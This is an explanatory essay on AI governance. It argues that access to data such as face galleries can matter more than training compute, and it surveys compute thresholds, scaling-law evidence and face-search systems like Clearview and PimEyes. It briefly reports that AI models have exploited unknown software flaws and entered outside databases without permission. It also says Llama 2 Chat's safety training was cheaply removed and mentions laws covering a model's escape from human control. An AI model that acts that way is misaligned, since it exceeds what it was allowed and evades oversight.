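# When access to data rather than compute determines whether an AI model is dangerous

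## What is the claim, and why do AI laws count compute instead?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's abilities depend on the amount of computation used to train it and on the data it learns from or looks up. Laws aimed at dangerous models mostly measure the computation. In the European Union and California, certain duties apply once training a model has taken more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) object that this approach leaves out data. They argue that a small model with sufficiently specific data can match a much larger one, and that counting operations will not identify it.

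Developers train the largest general chatbots for months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Given a photograph of a stranger in a crowd, such a chatbot can describe the coat, the street and the weather, but it cannot name the stranger unless the name and the face appeared together somewhere in its data. A face-recognition model can be thousands of times smaller. It only turns pictures of faces into lists of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Connected to a national database of passport photographs, it can return the stranger's name in moments. Laws that count compute cover the chatbot, but the recognition model falls far below their thresholds.

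### Parameters, training and FLOP

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Training adjusts these parameters. The computer feeds the model an example from the data, measures how far the output is from the right one (the "loss"), changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pre-training is the long first round, on a broad mass of text or images. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller dataset, such as legal documents or one illustrator's work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training.

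In these laws, "compute" means the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; the car's speed would correspond to a chip's operations per second. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip of the early 2020s, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26.

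As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This calculation includes the amount of data but not its content, so 15 trillion tokens of cookery would give the same total as 15 trillion tokens of medical records.

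### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators use compute because it helps predict how capable a model will be. For a given model design, more training compute lowers the loss predictably, a relationship known as a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler describe this chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, but they concede that each of these relationships is loose and that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

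Compute is also a convenient measure. Developers work out the number of operations before starting a training run that costs millions of dollars, so legal duties can begin before the model exists. Using less compute to stay below a legal threshold generally makes the model worse, which limits evasion. More compute also costs more money. At Heim and Koessler's admittedly optimistic prices, renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold in that range spares university laboratories and most start-ups. Finally, the company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation took place without seeing the model's design or its training data. That also means the measure cannot reflect what the data contain.

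Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that compute is easier to control than data. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a conspicuous power supply. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A published data file, by contrast, is easy to copy, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. This is a reason to govern compute even if data matter just as much. The argument is stronger for text scraped from the web, which is already widely available, than for a state's passport photographs, which are meant to stay on the state's own servers.

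Most supporters of compute thresholds want them to play a limited role. Heim and Koessler recommend using them as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of their actual abilities would then determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, and that other laws should partly address the dangers of low-compute models. They also think it would be difficult to replace compute with data, because compute is a single number while the quality and type of data vary along many dimensions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that it remains unclear what exactly counts as a data point.

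### Which thresholds apply in late 2026

The first compute threshold in force was set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial testing. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against intrusion. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

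In the United States, regulation has passed to the states. California's governor vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, but a lighter one, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. All three states use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The laws take effect on different dates, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also shows.

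| Legal text | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; published safety frameworks and outside audits from 2028 |

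A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, one of the draft's two sponsors released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a federal floor for AI legislation.

Lawmakers had good reason to focus on large general models. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the risks from such models were hypothetical not long ago, but that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. But the state laws are limited by the harms they cover as well as by their compute thresholds. They define catastrophic risk in nearly identical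 terms, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a serious crime that the model commits without supervision, or a model's escape from human control. A system that names every participant in a demonstration meets none of these conditions, even if its training took 10^27 operations. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not bring the passport-database system under these laws.

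### How the data-centred objection developed

The drafters of the 2023 executive order saw a gap, since they set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Four months later Sastry and colleagues discussed the gap openly, which carries weight because their paper argues for governing compute. Their example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It beat every human expert at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, at most a hundredth of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading chatbot model of 2023, required. Sastry and colleagues concede that if specialised models of this size could cause serious harm, compute governance might fail to stop them or might burden harmless work in the attempt. Such models would need "other policy approaches", and they give specialised military AI as an example.

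*The Limits of Thresholds*, published in July 2024 by the language-model developer Cohere, goes further. It argues that the characteristics of a training dataset affect how risky a model is, and that a compute count doesn't capture them. Cohere has a commercial interest in where regulators set thresholds, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

Gupta and colleagues generalized the complaint, arguing that capability comes from model and data together. They define data as any information a model encounters, in training or in use. They suggest that a model with trillions of parameters, if exposed only to Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. In their view, a model is harmful only in combination with particular data and a particular use. They support their position with benchmarks on which smaller models beat larger ones.

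They also distinguish retrieval from derivation. In retrieval, a model returns a sensitive item that was in the data, such as a credit card number. In derivation, it combines individually harmless items into something that none of them contained. Derivation is harder to address with rules about data, because an inspector could check every record in a dataset and find nothing to object to.

One of their complaints was soon outdated. In 2024 the American threshold of 10^26 seemed useless because no model on their list had reached it. But the largest, Google's Gemini 1.5, was already at an estimated 5 × 10^25, and the compute behind leading models was doubling roughly every six months.

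A more serious weakness is that the definition of data is so broad. Every model learns from something, so the statement that capability depends on both model and data can hardly be false, and a regulator can't use it to choose which of the two to control. The statement becomes useful when it is about which resource is scarce. If a hostile group already has the chips and a free model and lacks only the records, control of the records decides the outcome. Compute is the deciding factor when the records are on the open web but the group lacks a hundred million dollars' worth of computing. Read this way, the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that specialised low-compute models fall below the thresholds, but they differ over how much of the total danger such models represent.

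### Where data enters a system

The answer in any given case depends a good deal on the point at which the data come in.

A developer may train a model from scratch on specialised data, as Google DeepMind did with protein structures. What the model learns is spread through its parameters, so deleting the dataset afterwards does not remove the capability, and anyone who obtains the parameters also obtains the capability. Large general models take in sensitive material in the same way, sometimes by accident, and the large volume of ordinary text does not reliably dilute it. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that models are more likely to memorise unusual and duplicated items than average ones.

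Fine-tuning starts with a model that someone else has already trained. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, fine-tuning it requires only the additional dataset and modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200 on a single chip. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can increase a model's abilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They would still leave this work out of the legal count, because it adds so few operations and because re-measuring every modified version would be unworkable. The preamble of the EU's AI Act includes it. The disagreement hardly matters for a small model, since one per cent more compute will not bring it up to a threshold a thousand times higher.

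The remaining route is to let a system consult reference data while it runs, which involves no training. Chatbots do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from documents it was never trained on, and its parameters do not change. Face recognition works similarly. Its model is trained on many pictures of faces, but these need not include anyone it will later identify. To add a person, the operator stores one photograph and one name, which adds nothing to the training compute.

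When an AI system identifies people by searching stored records, the model may be harmless and freely available while the records make the system dangerous. Many phones unlock by comparing the camera image with a single stored face, the owner's. If an operator replaces that record with a national register, a model of the same kind can name the people at a demonstration with no further training. Whoever holds the records can also disable the system by withdrawing them, provided that no copies have leaked, because the system can't return names without them.

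## When is a model limited by its data rather than by compute?

A system that identifies faces by looking them up in a register stops working if it loses access to the register, however many chips its operator owns. It is harder to tell whether data is the limit for an ability that a model learns in training, because a developer who is short of good data can often use more compute instead. Several groups have measured how far compute can substitute for data in training language models.

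### The scaling law and a worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. One formula summarises their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next token can't always be predicted with certainty. A/N^a is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss due to limited data. A and B set the scale of these terms, and a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

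Suppose a developer has 10^8 tokens of text, roughly a thousand novels, and a model with 10^9 parameters. The developer can make the model ten times larger or collect ten times as much text. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so either choice multiplies the training compute by ten.

| Choice | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 parameters, 10^8 tokens | 6 × 10^17 | 0.354 | 2.363 | 4.407 |
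| Ten times the parameters | 6 × 10^18 | 0.162 | 2.363 | 4.215 |
| Ten times the data | 6 × 10^18 | 0.354 | 1.240 | 3.284 |

Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.19, while ten times the data lowers it by about 1.12, nearly six times as much. The original loss of 4.407 is equivalent to choosing among 82 equally likely tokens. The larger model reduces that number to 68, and the additional data reduces it to 27. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 4.05 if it were trained on the original text. This model is limited by its data, but a count of operations can't be used to tell whether it was improved with more parameters or more data.

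The example illustrates a mechanism and does not measure any hazard. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to general text (web pages, books, news and computer code), and their smallest training set was fifty times larger than the one in the example. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the two improvements become about 0.20 and 1.41. The paper also found that the formula fits poorly when a model has very few training tokens per parameter. The five models it fits worst had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the example has 0.1, so the example's exact figures are unreliable.

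Direct measurements support this. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of web text. When the models read the text only once, larger ones did worse, with the loss rising from 4.87 at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion. The researchers then let the models reread the text 16 to 32 times and tuned the training to discourage rote memorisation. Larger models then did better, but a twentyfold increase in size lowered the loss by only 0.28. According to the curve the researchers fitted to their results, four times as much fresh text would lower the largest model's loss by about 0.44 and the smallest model's by about 0.26. A shortage of data therefore raises a large model's loss more than a small one's. Hoffmann's formula doesn't capture this because it treats the two terms as independent.

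Under the corrected constants, data and model size are in balance at around 20 tokens per parameter. Below that ratio, additional text helps more than additional size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately go far beyond it, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. Such a model has plenty of general text, but its training data may include nothing about one navy's sonar recordings or one city's residents. Whether a model is data-limited therefore depends on the task, and the overall ratio is a poor guide for narrow tasks.

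### How far compute can replace missing data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer could achieve with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. The standard approach is to train larger models and repeat the same text more times. Both changes eventually made the results worse because the models fitted the training text too closely, and increasing the parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

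Better training methods got more out of the same text. The researchers used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorisation. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this combination would perform as well as the standard approach trained on 5.17 times as much text. The best system they built, a group of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched the standard approach trained on 3.75 times as much.

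Synthetic text, which a computer produces from the original documents, stretches the supply further. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model trained on 200 million real tokens and machine-written versions of them did as well as a model tuned for rereading would with 1.48 to 1.80 times as much real data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that producing such text took 19 to 27 per cent of the total computing time, and that the resulting models did better than models that reread the originals.

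At this scale, more compute can make up for a severalfold shortage of data, but these experiments provide no evidence that it can make up for a thousandfold shortage. They all used small models and general web text, so the ratio may be different for larger models or other kinds of data.

Kim and colleagues got a different result when they started from an existing model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and continued its training on mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests was initially 24 per cent. Standard training on 4 billion tokens raised it to 31 per cent, and training on the full 73 billion tokens raised it to 39 per cent. But a group of eight models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens reached 41 per cent, so additional computation replaced most of a large dataset. Llama's earlier training probably helped, since it would have included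 a good deal of mathematics. This is discouraging for anyone trying to restrict a specialised dataset, because developers who start from a capable open-weight model may need only a fraction of the data.

### Data that teach skills and data that record facts

In mathematics, more compute can make up for missing data because the rules are the same in every textbook. A model that never sees one set of exercises can learn the same skill from another, and a program can write new exercises and check the answers.

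Other data record facts, such as where a particular woman slept on a given night. A model can guess that she slept at home and will usually be right. But a stalker or a secret police force wants to know about the night she stayed elsewhere, and no amount of training will let a model identify that night without some trace of it, such as a phone record or a hotel booking.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction to explain why chatbots invent answers. It defines arbitrary facts as ones that follow no pattern, so that knowing many of them does not help with the next. Birthdays are its main example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

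They also prove that, after pre-training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know", which removes the error but does not supply the date. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason that pre-training should cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic.

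*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how computation can produce something worth learning in the case of skills. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that was given the rules of its games but no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In classical information theory, a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input, so AlphaZero should have learned almost nothing. The paper resolves this puzzle by considering a learner with limited computing power, which can find patterns by working through the consequences of simple rules that it could not have seen in advance. It distinguishes these reusable patterns from random content, such as a file of randomly generated access keys, which offers almost nothing to learn.

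Neither group applies its distinction to dangerous datasets, but it seems clear that restricting data that teach a skill makes the skill slower or more expensive to acquire, while restricting the only record of a fact can keep a model from learning it at all. For example, a computer can generate any number of plausible birthdays, but without a record it cannot determine which one is Kalai's.

Many datasets fall between the two. A laboratory measurement records a fact that follows from physics and chemistry, so a good enough model may predict it from other measurements. Another laboratory can also repeat the experiment, which is impossible for a record of what happened last night. Controlling scientific data is therefore likely to delay dangerous models, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the measurements are to predict or reproduce.

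A model that answers factual questions from memory needs enough parameters to store the facts. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared factual questions with programming tasks at nine compute budgets. For the same budget, the best model for factual questions had more parameters and was trained on less text than the best model for programming. The difference remained when the researchers equalised the share of relevant training material. They tentatively suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. So a model that has to memorise a population register would need to be large as well as trained on the register. An operator can avoid this by keeping the register outside the model as reference data, which a small model can search.

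### Retrieval and derivation

The effectiveness of data controls also depends on whether a model retrieves a stored item or derives a new one, a distinction Gupta and colleagues draw. In one of their examples of retrieval, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce personal details of dozens of people from its training data. In their example of derivation, a system combines ideas from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks into instructions for a toy rocket.

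Gupta and colleagues think a model is extremely unlikely to produce a person's social security number if nobody gave it that number. Controlling every copy of the data is therefore enough to prevent a model from retrieving arbitrary facts.

To derive information it wasn't given, a model needs both relevant data and the ability to reason from it, and more compute improves that ability. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues considered the limits of derivation unclear, and one of their examples was a model that turns a description of a software flaw into code that exploits it. By 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's report noted, models were finding unknown flaws themselves. As models improve, deleting a sensitive record protects less, because a capable model may reconstruct it from harmless records that nobody thought to protect. For instance, a model can infer a home address from a series of delivery times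 and bus journeys, though it still needs that data.

### Does size matter first and data later?

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the two limits apply in order. A model first has to become fluent, meaning that it learns the form of a good answer, such as grammar for a language model or the usual shape of an outline for a system that marks objects in pictures. They suppose that size is the main limit at this stage. Once the model is fluent enough, it improves further by becoming more correct, and better data should then help more than greater size. If a model is asked what Saturn's rings are made of, they would count "rock, water" as a failure, while a good answer would describe countless particles of ice and rock in full sentences.

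They present this as a hypothesis and concede that fluency and correctness are hard to separate. If it held, a regulator could look for the model size at which a given task becomes data-limited, and examine the data of every model above that size. Gupta and colleagues call for a tool to find these sizes.

The later measurements do not support a fixed order. In Xu and colleagues' fitted formula, the limit depends on size and data together and shifts gradually. For their 72-million-parameter model with 100 million tokens, the formula implies that a given percentage increase in data helps slightly more than the same increase in size. With 400 million tokens, increasing size helps about twice as much as increasing data. Adding data therefore moves the same model from data-limited to size-limited, the reverse of the proposed order. This suggests that no single size marks the boundary, although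 it is not a direct test because loss does not separate fluency from correctness. Roberts and colleagues' result on factual questions also fits the hypothesis poorly, since additional parameters helped most with factual correctness.

Gupta and colleagues support their broader case with several comparisons between models. The most striking uses RefCOCO, which tests whether a system can mark the part of a photograph described by a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt". The score is the overlap between the marked region and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a more general Google model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

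A model's size can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a narrow task. The task here is harmless, although Gupta and colleagues point out that the same technique can assess damaged buildings or pick out military targets. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of data, because the two models differ in design and purpose as well as training data. A specialist model can also lose its lead if the next general model is better.

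Several of their other examples are about better designs. Pixelfly, a method for efficient training, preserved accuracy on the image collection ImageNet while removing 68 per cent of the parameters on average. The paper also gives a 200 per cent reduction in training operations, which is impossible as stated. Successive designs also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in under a year, while the operations fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. These must be the operations needed to process one image, since training takes vastly more. Both examples changed the design and kept the same benchmark, so they are evidence that compute thresholds become outdated, which is a different criticism from the one about data.

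Their question-answering example is more relevant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 normally did much better than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, but after fine-tuning to answer from supplied documents, Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3.5. Llama 2's base model stayed the same, so its improvement came from the additional training, though GPT-3.5 did not receive the same training.

In a cleaner test than any of these, Roberts and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOP and varied the share of computer code in the training text from about 11 per cent to more than 80 per cent. On programming tasks, the models trained on more code had a lower loss than models trained on the original mixture with the next larger compute budget. The content of the data can therefore matter more than a step up in compute. However, programming is a skill and these models were small, so the experiment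 does not show how hazardous data would affect a model.

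## How do face databases and camera networks turn small models into tracking systems?

Face search uses a small neural network to tell faces apart and a gallery of reference photographs linked to names to identify people. Researchers have measured both parts, so we can see how much each contributes and what it costs.

### From a photograph to a name

Software first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns this image into a fixed-length list of numbers, often 512, called a template. A search compares the new template with every template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.

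The individual numbers in a template don't correspond to everyday features such as the width of a nose. During training, the network processes many photographs of many people, and each adjustment to its parameters moves templates of the same person closer together and templates of different people further apart. The trained network can also distinguish people who weren't in those photographs.

The operator decides how to use the scores. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, describes two settings. In an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, and a person reviews them. In "lights out" identification, nobody reviews the results, so the system returns only candidates whose scores pass a threshold.

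Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first even when he searched with a full-profile photograph taken ten years later. The vendor ROC (2025) reports searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

### What the network costs to train

In 2021 a typical high-accuracy face-recognition network had 65 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WebFace260M*, trained one on 42 million photographs of 2 million people in 233 hours, using a single machine with eight graphics chips. The finished system takes about half a second per comparison on one core of an ordinary processor, including the time to find the face.

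The paper gives enough detail to estimate the training compute. Processing one face takes 12.1 billion operations, and training roughly triples that. With 42.5 million faces and 20 passes through the data, the total is 12.1 × 10^9 × 3 × 42.5 × 10^6 × 20, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. If the paper counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, as is common, the total doubles to about 6 × 10^19. Even that is less than 1/160,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

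More training faces made the network better. With the threshold set so that one in 100,000 pairs of different people would wrongly match, it failed to recognise 4.95 per cent of true pairs after training on about 4 million faces, 2.34 per cent after 12 million and 1.58 per cent after 42 million. On IJB-C, a public test with difficult photographs, Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the network. These are the shares of true pairs it missed, with one false match allowed per 10,000 comparisons:

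| Network | About 4 million training faces | 42 million training faces |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million parameters | 6.87% | 5.78% |
| 65 million parameters | 3.23% | 2.30% |

Here, using the larger network improved accuracy more than using ten times as much data did, although the larger network needs only about six times as many operations per face. So data alone does not explain the accuracy of recognition networks. But a small company could afford any network in the table.

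Accurate labels also reduced errors. In MS1M, an older public collection of 10 million celebrity photographs, about half the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues used software to discard the doubtful pictures, leaving 4.9 million. The network trained on this smaller set missed 3.45 per cent of true pairs on IJB-C, compared with 6.55 per cent when trained on the full set.

Face photographs for training were once scarce outside large companies. Google had used 200 million and Facebook 500 million, all private. Zhu and colleagues narrowed the gap by taking 4 million names from two public databases, mainly the film site IMDb, and downloading pictures of each person through Google's image search. A network trained on the cleaned data came third among 430 entries in a NIST test. Although the owners of several public face collections have since withdrawn them, a model that can compare faces is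 no longer hard to get. It is harder to get a gallery, the set of identified faces that the model searches for a match.

### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in New York in 2017. A few engineers wrote programs that copied pictures of faces from social networks, news sites and other public web pages, and adapted a recognition method from published research. A customer uploads a photograph of a stranger and receives similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages often include the person's name, so Clearview did not need a government register to identify people.

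Clearview AI's collection of face images has grown quickly. In 2022 it held more than 20 billion images, and the company had 3,100 law enforcement clients in the United States, including the FBI, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. By June 2024 it held 50 billion, and police had run 2 million searches in a year, twice as many as the year before, according to The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*. The company's current figure, on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page, is more than 70 billion. All these numbers come from Clearview. The collection totals are for images, and one person may appear in hundreds of them.

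Ukraine has used Clearview AI's facial recognition system in its war with Russia. By late 2023, eighteen Ukrainian government agencies had access to it and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. In September 2025, the investigations branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement in February 2026 for "tactical targeting" and analyzing networks of people.

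Compute was not the obstacle to making Clearview's images searchable. If Clearview used a network like the one Zhu and colleagues trained, turning 70 billion images into templates would take 0.8 to 1.7 × 10^21 operations. That is almost 30 times the compute used to train the network, but thousands of times less than 10^25 operations. The templates would fill about 140 terabytes, which fits in a few server racks.

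The scarce resource was Clearview's searchable collection of photographs. Unlike the pictures in a passport register, these were already public, and Clearview contributed the work of gathering them and a willingness to ignore objections from the sites and people concerned. European regulators have fined the company, and the EU now bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. Removing a photograph from a website does not delete a copy Clearview has already made.

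### PimEyes and the camera glasses

Clearview sells mainly to governments. PimEyes, a face search engine that also draws on the public web, is open to anyone who pays. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes I-XRAY, a system that two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built using PimEyes in 2024.

The students wore Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses and streamed the video live to Instagram. A computer program detected faces in the stream and sent them to PimEyes. A language model then extracted a name and occupation from the search results, and the program looked up the name in other public sources. According to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*, the output could include a home address, a phone number, relatives and part of a Social Security number. The students tried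 the system on unsuspecting people in public.

They built the system from existing glasses, face search and a language model, and trained no model themselves. Other cameras would have worked too. Compute played some part, because the language model was a large general one, but the system used it to read web pages and extract names. It would have had no pages to read without the face index, and the system would have found only a name without the sites that list addresses.

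Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, and PimEyes banned their accounts, its director told Biometric Update in *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'*. The ban stopped two people who had published a video of what they were doing, but a stalker who runs a few searches a week and tells nobody would be much harder to spot.

### Why a larger gallery produces more wrong matches

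Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The average number of false candidates per search is the size of the gallery multiplied by this rate. A gallery of 10,000 faces yields 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 false candidates per search, or one in every hundred searches. A gallery of 10 million yields an average of 10 per search.

The larger gallery also contains more of the people an operator might want to find. In a country of 20 million adults, a random passer-by has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the smaller gallery and a 1 in 2 chance of being in the larger one. The larger gallery covers a thousand times as many people and produces a thousand times as many false matches. If police scan passers-by at random, false matches outnumber true ones by 20 to 1 with either gallery (0.01 to 0.0005 per scan with the smaller, 10 to 0.5 with the larger), but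 with the larger gallery almost every scan produces a list of innocent people.

A false match rate of one in a million is a setting, and an operator can make it stricter, though the system will then miss more true matches. With good algorithms, that increase is now very small. NIST's leaderboard sets the threshold so that three in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery give a false alarm, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* explains. With 12 million faces in the gallery, this corresponds to about one false match in 4 billion comparisons, if each comparison is independent. At that setting, the best algorithm of early 2025, from the Japanese company NEC, missed only 0.07 per cent of the people who were in a gallery of police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The best result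 in 2023 was 0.12 per cent.

| Faces in gallery | False candidates per search at 1 in a million | At 1 in 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0000025 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.0025 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 0.3 |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | 17.5 |

Even with the stricter setting, most searches of the largest scraped collections would return wrong faces. The last two rows are rough estimates, because the collections hold several pictures of the same person and an operator may search only part of them.

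Real searches also differ from this calculation in ways that increase errors. The mugshots in NIST's test are well lit and face the camera, while a face in a street camera frame may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Grother shows that very small images of two different people can receive high similarity scores. Most algorithms also fail to tell twins and siblings apart.

False matches are also more common for some groups than others. Grother reports on one algorithm whose threshold should produce a false match in one of every 500 searches. The actual rate was about one in 16 for women born in East Asia and about one in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe. Age affects how often algorithms miss a true match. An algorithm that Clearview submitted in 2024 missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men when their reference photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

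Investigative searches use no threshold, so the system always returns eight candidates. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all eight are innocent, and the reviewer has to reject them all, even though the system chose them for their resemblance to the suspect. Grother rates algorithms as far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, which makes human review a weak safeguard. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after searches wrongly matched them to suspects.

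### Face search in immigration enforcement

A system much like the passport-register example is already in use. US immigration agents can search for faces with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which draws on Department of Homeland Security databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Agents have used it on people they suspected of being in the country illegally and on American protesters, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

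Agents used the app during Operation Metro Surge, which sent thousands of federal officers into the Minneapolis area in early 2026. The opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) calls face recognition integral to the operation and cites the city's estimate of 4,000 arrests. That figure does not show how many arrests began with a scan or would have happened without one.

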